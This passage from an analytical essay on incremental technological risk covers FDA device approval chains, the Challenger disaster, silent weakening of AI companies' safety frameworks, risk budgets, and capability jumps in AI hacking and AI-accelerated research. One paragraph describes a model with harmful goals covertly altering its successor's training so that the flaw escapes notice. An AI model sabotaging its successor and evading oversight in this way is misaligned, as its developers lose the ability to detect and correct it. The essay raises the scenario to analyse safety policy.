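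Defenders of iterative deployment will answer that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the same argument applies again to each later round of development, and that people and institutions can apply the lessons only so fast. They add that near-perfect safety requires precision that destruction doesn't. Similarly, anyone can damage the wall behind a target, but hitting the innermost tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye at all.

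Their conclusion depends heavily on assuming that failure is certain. Suppose that without safety measures, a failure is sure to happen early and kill 100,000 people, while with them, any failure would come later and kill 10 million. If the measures only postpone the failure, they make it a hundred times worse. But if they reduce the chance that it ever happens to 0.5%, expected deaths fall to 50,000. The measures reduce expected deaths as long as they bring that chance below 1%.

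The climb argument works if the risk of each step stays constant, since a failure will come sooner or later. It is much weaker if the risk keeps halving. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock make the climb easier, and a falling climber can grab one. A reliable way to shut down a misbehaving model might likewise both prevent AI failures and limit their harm.

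### The ancestors of a hip implant

American regulators have approved medical devices step by step for decades. Under the 510(k) procedure, which dates from a 1976 law, a manufacturer can usually sell a new device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. That device may have reached the market the same way, and so may the one before it, back to devices from before 1976, many of which nobody had tested for safety. Congress wanted high-risk devices to go through a stricter review that requires clinical data, but it let them use 510(k) temporarily. At the end of 2012, 19 types of high-risk device were still using it.

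The DePuy ASR XL was a metal-on-metal hip implant, in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. By September, Australia's national registry of joint replacements was reporting that surgeons had to replace it unusually often. In England and Wales, about 13% of patients who received it needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip implants. DePuy recalled it worldwide in 2010.

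Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ancestry of the ASR XL hip implant through 95 devices and more than five decades in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*. The implant combined a porous surface, a metal-on-metal joint and an unusually large ball. Its 2008 clearance relied on different ancestors for different features, and none had all three. Some of the large balls came from partial hip replacements, in which the metal moves against the patient's own cartilage rather than a metal cup. The metal-on-metal joint went back to three hip implants from before 1976, which had gone out of use long before 2008 because they failed so often.

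Each comparison covered only part of the new implant, and nobody had to check how well the ancestors had worked. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses "predicate creep" to describe how a chain of such comparisons can lead to a very different device. Surgical meshes are another example. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each and found no public clinical data for any of them.

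A later study, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023), examined 156 devices that had undergone the FDA's most serious type of recall between 2017 and 2021. Predecessors could be identified for 127 of them, and 44% of these had relied on a predecessor with a recall of the same type. Devices cleared on the basis of such a predecessor were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to face a serious recall. The University of Minnesota reports similar results from a study of more than 35,000 devices, in which those that cited three or more predecessors under recall were about 81% more likely to be recalled than those that cited none.

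The stricter review hasn't prevented recalls either. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices approved that way had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices. The stricter review handles the most dangerous devices, so the higher rate doesn't show that it is worse. But the finding suggests that approval by comparison works tolerably well for simple products. The danger is greatest when nobody checks how a high-risk device's predecessors performed.

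### Challenger

People can check every step carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied an example in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They investigated and concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and the flights continued. When damage appeared on later flights, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

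Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk and didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Each decision looked reasonable in light of the earlier ones.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters advised against launching Challenger the next morning because they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. NASA managers questioned their evidence, and the company's management withdrew the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

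All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster in 1986 returned safely, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended in disaster. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 70%, so such a run was likely even though the shuttle was dangerous. Small steps do provide information, as incrementalists argue, but people can take a lucky escape as a sign that they were too cautious.

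### Revisions to safety frameworks

AI companies also change their own rules in steps. For *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu collected all the public versions that could be found of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with what each company had published about its changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and, with help from Anthropic's Claude models, recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added each one. A change counted as silent unless someone who read only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

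Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Companies also added 173 commitments. If those additions are counted as changes, the 230 made up a little under half of the total.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. These eight contained 392 material changes, and for 252 of them (64%) the company didn't say what had happened to the commitment. This is a strict count, because it includes cases where the company named the general kind of commitment. For 118 of the 392 changes (30%), the company didn't mention even that. It didn't say what had happened for 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones.

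In one of the changes, Google DeepMind revised a threshold for AI research that it had defined as a substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new wording was "substantially accelerating from historical rates", dropping the example and the dates. The company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its capability levels.

Vaughan's work suggests one explanation, which is that specialists in a large organisation see their own part of the work and nobody sees how all the small departures add up. Zhu thinks this could explain why accounts are incomplete, but not why companies leave out weakened commitments more often. That pattern fits better with theories that organisations show outsiders their most favourable side, though Zhu doesn't infer that anyone intended to mislead.

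The study has limits. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, and the other coders were all language models. The count also gives an outdated clause the same weight as a promise to stop training. And a company can weaken its promises while its models become safer, so the figures don't show that the risk has risen. They do show how outsiders can lose track of the changes, because an auditor who checks a company against its current framework treats every earlier weakening as normal.

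Williams and colleagues expect the same problem when several companies relax their safeguards a little at a time. They compare it to the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up, and think the problem is especially likely while no regulator or other body monitors the total risk.

### Slippery slopes

Risks can add up even when the steps are unrelated. A slippery slope requires one step to make the next more likely. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, describes several ways this can happen.

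The first step may make the next one cheaper. A city that installs cameras to catch speeding drivers has already paid for much of what it would need to track people's movements. A company that builds a huge data centre for one model can train the next at less extra cost. The first step may also change people's attitudes, since many assume that if the law allows something it can't be very bad. Or people may not bother to resist a small change, although they would have fought a large one. Finally, the first step can give its supporters more power. A company that earns billions from one model can spend more on lobbying for permission to release the next.

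Someone who approves of a first step on its own may still have a good reason to oppose it if it makes a harmful later step more likely. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 10 units but makes a later release, which would do 100 units of harm, 5 percentage points more likely. The added expected harm is 5 units, so the first release is still worth it. If the increase is 20 points, the added expected harm is 20 units, which outweighs the benefit.

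Anyone who argues this way has to show that some mechanism leads from one step to the next. Otherwise they could object to any innovation by imagining something terrible that might follow it. Zhu's study doesn't show this, because one weakened commitment can follow another without being caused by it. Better evidence would be a company citing an earlier relaxation, its own or a rival's, as its reason for weakening another commitment.

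### Budgets and stopping points

One proposed solution to Quinn's puzzle, discussed in White (2017), is for the man to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he isn't being irrational if he planned to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26, which is also acceptable. This seems right for one sensible person. But a fixed stopping point is more useful to ten competitors who each want to turn the dial further, because once it is at 26, one of them will ask for 27.

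A total risk budget is a stopping point of this kind. A regulator decides how much risk the whole series may carry, and each step uses up part of it. If the budget is 2% and developers plan twenty equal steps, each may carry a risk of about 0.1%. If nobody knows how many steps there will be, the regulator can let each one use half of what remains, so the first may carry 1%, the second 0.5% and the third 0.25%. This makes the incrementalist's hopeful assumption a requirement, because a developer who expects the lessons from one model to halve the risk of the next would have to demonstrate that reduction before releasing the next model.

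The allowance for the seventh step would be only about 0.016%, but nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely. In practice, the rule might stop development after a few steps. Its defenders could reply that developers who can't tell whether they have exceeded the budget shouldn't assume they haven't.

An annual budget would also remove the advantage of dividing a large step into small ones. Krueger mentioned a similar idea, a limit on how fast a developer may increase the added risk, and said he had not seen anyone propose one. Regulators would have to divide the annual budget among all developers, as with the industry-wide limit described earlier.

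Some remedies don't require anyone to measure the total risk. Regulators could demand a full assessment after every few models, even if each is similar to the last. They could also bar developers from relying on a predecessor that later proved dangerous, which would have broken the hip implant's chain of predecessors. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. None of these remedies limits the total risk, but they would make gradual change easier to notice.

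### How to tell whether the risk is falling

The defence of small steps depends on whether the risk per step is falling, but catastrophes are too rare to show whether it is. Researchers would need around 4,700 steps at each risk level to reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk.

Smaller failures are common enough to count. Suppose one model causes 100 serious incidents per billion hours of use in its first six months, the next causes 50 and the one after that 25. That fall would be too large to attribute to chance. The Australian joint registry could detect problems with the ASR XL hip implant quickly because it also recorded the implants that didn't fail, which let it compare failure rates. A similar registry for AI would need to record how much people used each model as well as what went wrong.

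The counts could still mislead, because they also depend on how closely a company monitors its models. Outside testers could correct for this by testing the old and new models equally thoroughly. They could also record how many dangerous behaviours the developer found before release and how many were found only afterwards. If the second number keeps growing, the developer's testing is not keeping up with its models.

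Before each release, developers could also publish a forecast of how many incidents they expect. If the real number repeatedly exceeds the forecast, they don't yet understand their models well enough to say that the risk is falling. The climb argument may also be right if incidents become rarer but the worst ones become much more destructive.

The space shuttle engineers had data on O-ring damage, but little of it came from launches in cold weather. A record of AI incidents would have a similar gap if a new model could do something that no earlier model could.

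## Whether a new step changes the kind of risk

All three status-quo arguments depend on the new step resembling something that already exists. Even the participation argument applies to a new kind of danger only if someone else is about to create that danger too.

People usually measure the size of a step on a single scale, such as a test score or the number of laboratories in a country. A step can be small on that scale while the rest of the risk profile changes a great deal. Five questions help to find such changes:

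1. Does the step supply the last missing part of something harmful? A gang with a van, a map and a buyer can't rob a vault until one of them learns to open it.
2. Can people undo the step, and the harm it might do? A manufacturer can recall a faulty kettle, but nobody can recall rats that have escaped onto an island of ground-nesting birds.
3. Does it let more people cause the harm?
4. Would failures come together? Ten thousand taxi drivers have their accidents separately. If one program drives all ten thousand cars, a bad update could make them crash on the same morning.
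5. Will people use it for something new? A painkiller with a long record in adults has no record in newborn babies.

A new step isn't wrong just because it changes the kind of risk. Driverless taxis, for example, may be worth having even if their accidents come in clusters. But when the kind of risk changes, the record of the older practice is weak evidence about the new one, so whoever wants to take the step needs other evidence.

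A rise in the number of people who can cause a harm is easy to overlook, because the most skilled of them can do no more than before. Suppose 100 specialists could make a certain weapon, and each has a one-in-10-million chance per year of using it, which means one attack every 100,000 years on average. If a new tool lets a million people make the weapon, and each is as unlikely to use it as a specialist, there will be an attack about once a decade, even though researchers who tested the tool only on specialists would find no change in what they could do.

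### A known virus and a new one

In the earlier case, one more laboratory starts working with a virus that others already hold. Suppose ten laboratories have the virus, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting it out. Doctors have a vaccine, so an outbreak would kill about 1,000 people. An eleventh laboratory would add one expected death a year.

Now suppose the eleventh laboratory alters the virus so that the vaccine no longer works, and an outbreak would kill 10 million people. The building, the staff and the chance of a leak are the same as before, but the laboratory adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. The number of laboratories doesn't show this difference, because it rises from ten to eleven in both cases.

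The laboratory can destroy its samples later, but it can't make the altered genetic sequence secret again once it has published it. A twelfth laboratory could then defend the same work on the grounds that the altered virus already exists. The comparison between old and new is therefore useful only if someone makes it before the first laboratory starts. Many altered viruses would spread less well than the original, so a new virus isn't necessarily dangerous, but there is no record of outbreaks to show whether it is.

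Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its safety policy, which has separate capability thresholds for existing and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for existing weapons if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use one. Such a model mainly increases the number of people who can do harm. A model that crosses the threshold for novel weapons, described earlier, mainly adds the risk that a well-funded team could make a weapon nobody has prepared for.

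### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave a few major technology companies access so that they could repair their software first, as the think tank IAPS describes in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests and had caused no catastrophe.

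Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make the program do something forbidden. Epoch AI assessed these two abilities separately and reached different conclusions about them.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was only about as good as GPT-5.5. Others had relied on tests in which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the gap that newer, harder tests revealed.

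The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

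A large gain in just one of the two abilities can matter a great deal, because an attack needs both. Suppose an older model finds a usable flaw in 80% of its targets but can exploit only 5% of those flaws, so it succeeds against 4% of targets. A new model that finds no more flaws but can exploit half of them succeeds against 40%. A step can supply a missing part in this way, and Epoch AI's evidence fits that pattern fairly well. Earlier models could rarely write exploits that let an attacker run any code they liked, whereas Mythos Preview often could.

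Other parts of the risk depended on how Anthropic distributed the model. Only a few companies could use it, so the number of possible attackers hardly changed, and Anthropic could still switch it off. An open-weight model with the same abilities would have let far more people carry out attacks, and nobody could have withdrawn it. In either case, many computers could fail at once, because millions run the same operating systems and browsers, and one exploit may work on all of them.

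On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it didn't define. Anthropic still releases its strongest models in public and restricted versions. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are variants of one underlying model, and that only vetted organisations can use Mythos. A rival therefore couldn't defend an unfiltered release by pointing out that the public already has Fable.

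### When AI speeds up AI research

The danger in the Mythos case comes from attackers outside the company. A model that helps build its successors could change the risk even if no one outside the company used it, because new abilities might arrive faster than people can test them or build defences.

Anthropic has a capability threshold for this, which it can reach in two ways. The first is that its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects the doubling in the pace of AI progress described earlier (a "dramatic acceleration" in the policy), and the trend also seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

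Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by $g$, a year at double the rate multiplies it by $g^2$. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective scale would grow by a factor of 9 in a normal year and 81 in a year at double the rate. Making each researcher twice as productive may not double the rate, because researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

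The condition about further acceleration matters most to whether the kind of risk changes. Suppose each new generation of models normally takes 12 months. If AI doubles the speed once, each generation takes 6 months, and ten of them take five years. If instead each generation halves the time needed for the next, they take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and any number of them fits into two years.

Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research several times since adding it in October 2024. In March 2025, it split the threshold into two, one for the ability to automate entry-level research and one for the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. After rewriting the whole policy in February 2026, it changed the details of the threshold in April and again in July. In July, Anthropic decided that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because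 the trend might simply continue. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July rule makes sense for detecting a runaway acceleration, but it could miss heavy dependence on AI. If a shortage of chips would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools restored it to normal, the company would depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold. If its models shared a hidden flaw, that flaw could affect a great deal of its research.

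### The filings of November 2026

SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, judged that progress had not yet doubled but was "less confident" of this than before. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company's best tests based on research tasks were no longer informative because the models scored too close to the maximum.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to tell investors about such risks. It wrote in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 2 November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it wrote that it had now met the threshold. Its grounds were the company's general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not the observed performance of current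 ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes both filings and compares them with the safety documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, in which Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold but calls this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the second amendment and the safety documentation can both be true, because the amendment is about the direction of the company's research and the documentation is about a single model.

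Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past this threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement applies if the company crosses the threshold through its overall pace rather than through any one model.

Between the two filings, the research nonprofit METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of it to AI. Staff who used the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which shows that a researcher's sense of speed can differ greatly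 from the company's rate of progress.

The estimate is too close to 2 to tell from the data alone whether the rate has doubled. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, nonetheless concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

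Crossing the threshold doesn't mean a catastrophe is close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold by then.

### Releasing a model or building with it

In December 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that a company's own use of a model is more dangerous than its public release, although companies usually treat release as the dangerous step and their own use as routine. Amodei had proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 days before a company uses a new model to train the next. Patel wants the period to begin only when the company releases the model to the public. AdamYedidia (2026) summarises the reasoning in *Dwarkesh on public model release*: if a company isn't confident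 that it can stop people from misusing a model, it certainly shouldn't let the model build its successor, because the stakes of doing so are higher.

Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. New releases may become unpopular as they threaten more jobs, and companies may come to care more about reaching superintelligence first than about selling today's models. Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which estimated that about a third of all Claude usage was by Anthropic itself, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year.

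This argument is convincing for a model that might have harmful goals. Customers who catch a model misbehaving can complain or stop using it, but a model that quietly alters its successor's training may pass a flaw on to many later models, and people may notice too late to remove it. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for such sabotage and explains that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. The threshold depends on what a model can do, how much people rely on it, and what they let it access, so a company could cross it by giving an old model more access.

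The argument works less well for a model that is dangerous only when people misuse it. Suppose a model reliably obeys its users and could design a virus for anyone who asked. A company might safely use it to write training code while keeping it from the public. Patel's rule would make the company choose between releasing the model recklessly and giving up a fairly safe internal use.

Patel also thinks that a trouble-free period on the market would be good evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor. AdamYedidia finds the rest of the proposal convincing but doubts this, and the doubt seems justified. Ordinary customers ask for recipes, contracts and code. Hardly any of them give the model a chance to influence how a company trains and tests its next one, so their experience provides little evidence about how the model would behave if it had that chance.

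### Lines drawn on a slope

If companies keep their best models to themselves, outsiders may see a sudden jump where insiders saw steady progress. A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects this. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and its research begins to move twice as fast. Each public model will then improve on the last by twice as much as before, though nothing abrupt has happened inside the company.

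Many observers think that AI progress is mostly continuous in this sense. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the earlier trend given its size and the time that had passed, though he regards the new ability to build larger models as effectively a break in the trend. If progress is continuous, a model just above a capability threshold differs little from one just below it.

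Anthropic ran into this problem with its own thresholds. It had hoped they would mark clear points at which the whole industry would act. But according to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, some models came close to a threshold without clear evidence that they had crossed it, which the company called a "zone of ambiguity".

The continuity view is a good reason not to assume that risk jumps at a threshold. It doesn't show that each step carries the same kind of risk as the last, because a smooth gain in ability can have an abrupt effect. For example, if an attack on a company's network takes 50 steps and a single mistake ends it, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

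| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 61% |

A test of single steps would show steady improvement from 90% to 99%, while the attack went from almost hopeless to likely to succeed. The evidence on Mythos Preview looks somewhat like this. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on separate hacking challenges but significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI notes that the model completed one of these simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it.

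Acceleration can also be mistaken for a single jump. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the rate of progress has risen when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but that someone who looks only at the public models could see one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

Smooth progress is easier to predict, so a developer has less excuse for being surprised by it. A developer that believes its models follow a trend can estimate when one will reach a dangerous ability and prepare safeguards beforehand. Mythos Preview arrived seven months ahead of the trend, so people defending computer networks had seven fewer months to prepare.

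### Who has to prove it

Developers may recognise a change in the kind of risk only after taking the step. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic warned investors it might discover new abilities in a model after deploying it, and might then have to withdraw or retrain it. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The August Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse, which the company hadn't spotted earlier.

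Critics can't show that a new step differs from earlier ones if the developer withholds the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also judged that the public August report understated the acceleration. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may well be right, but a company that withholds evidence, even for good reasons, can't expect outsiders to prove their case without it.

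Anthropic accepted the burden of proof in principle in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that its models were far enough from each threshold, because tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers. The same revision removed a fixed safety margin, which left the policy without a fixed measure of "far enough". Anthropic thought the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

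A developer can reasonably object that nobody can prove the absence of every unknown danger, and that delay does harm too. While companies waited for certainty about Mythos Preview, for example, they would have left flaws in their own software unrepaired. A simple calculation shows when a check is worth the delay. Let $p$ be the chance that the step has changed the kind of risk, $q$ the chance that the check would reveal the change, $L$ the loss that people could then avoid, and $D$ the cost of waiting. The check is worthwhile if

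$$p\,q\,L > D$$

Suppose a new step has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, a month of checks has a 50% chance of catching the problem first, and the month's delay costs $200 million. If the harm is irreversible and would cost $100 billion, the checks are worth $500 million, so the developer should wait. If the developer could withdraw the product at the first sign of trouble and limit the loss to $10 billion, the checks are worth only $50 million, and going ahead is reasonable. A developer should therefore have to prove more before taking a step that is harder to reverse. Waiting achieves little, however, if the checks are very unlikely to catch the problem, as when the only tests available are ones that every recent model passes.

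### What to measure before the step

Developers could raise $q$ by forecasting test scores as well as incidents. A result outside the range they expected from the trend would call for a full assessment. The tests have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement and should cover whole attacks as well as single steps.

Testers also need to separate ability from effort. They could give an old model and a new one the same budget and the same software, then count how many flaws each finds and how many it can exploit. Such a trial would have settled the question Epoch AI had to leave open about Mythos Preview. Repeating it with both amateurs and experts using the models would show whether the new model mainly helps skilled attackers or lets more people carry out attacks.

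Researchers can also measure whether models would fail together. Suppose they plant 100 errors in some code, and an old model and a new one each miss 20. If their mistakes were independent, both models would miss only about 4 of the same errors. If they miss 18 of the same errors, a company gains little by having one model check the other's work. To test whether harm could be undone, a developer could practise withdrawing a model and removing its work from later projects, and time how long this takes.

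For AI research, the best measurement might be an experiment inside the company. Managers could randomly assign projects to teams using either the newest model or last year's, and compare how fast the projects progress. This would be more reliable than asking staff how productive they feel. The company would need to repeat the experiment regularly and include unreleased models, because the acceleration METR measured appeared only when those models were included in the data.

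Even good measurements leave a range, and METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 included both a modest acceleration and one well past the threshold of 2. A company that waits until the whole range lies above 2 will probably act late. It could instead set an earlier threshold, such as an estimate of 1.5, and have stronger safeguards ready by the time the estimate reaches 2. Anthropic's policy mentions that it may be sensible to set earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have milder requirements, but the July version doesn't set any.
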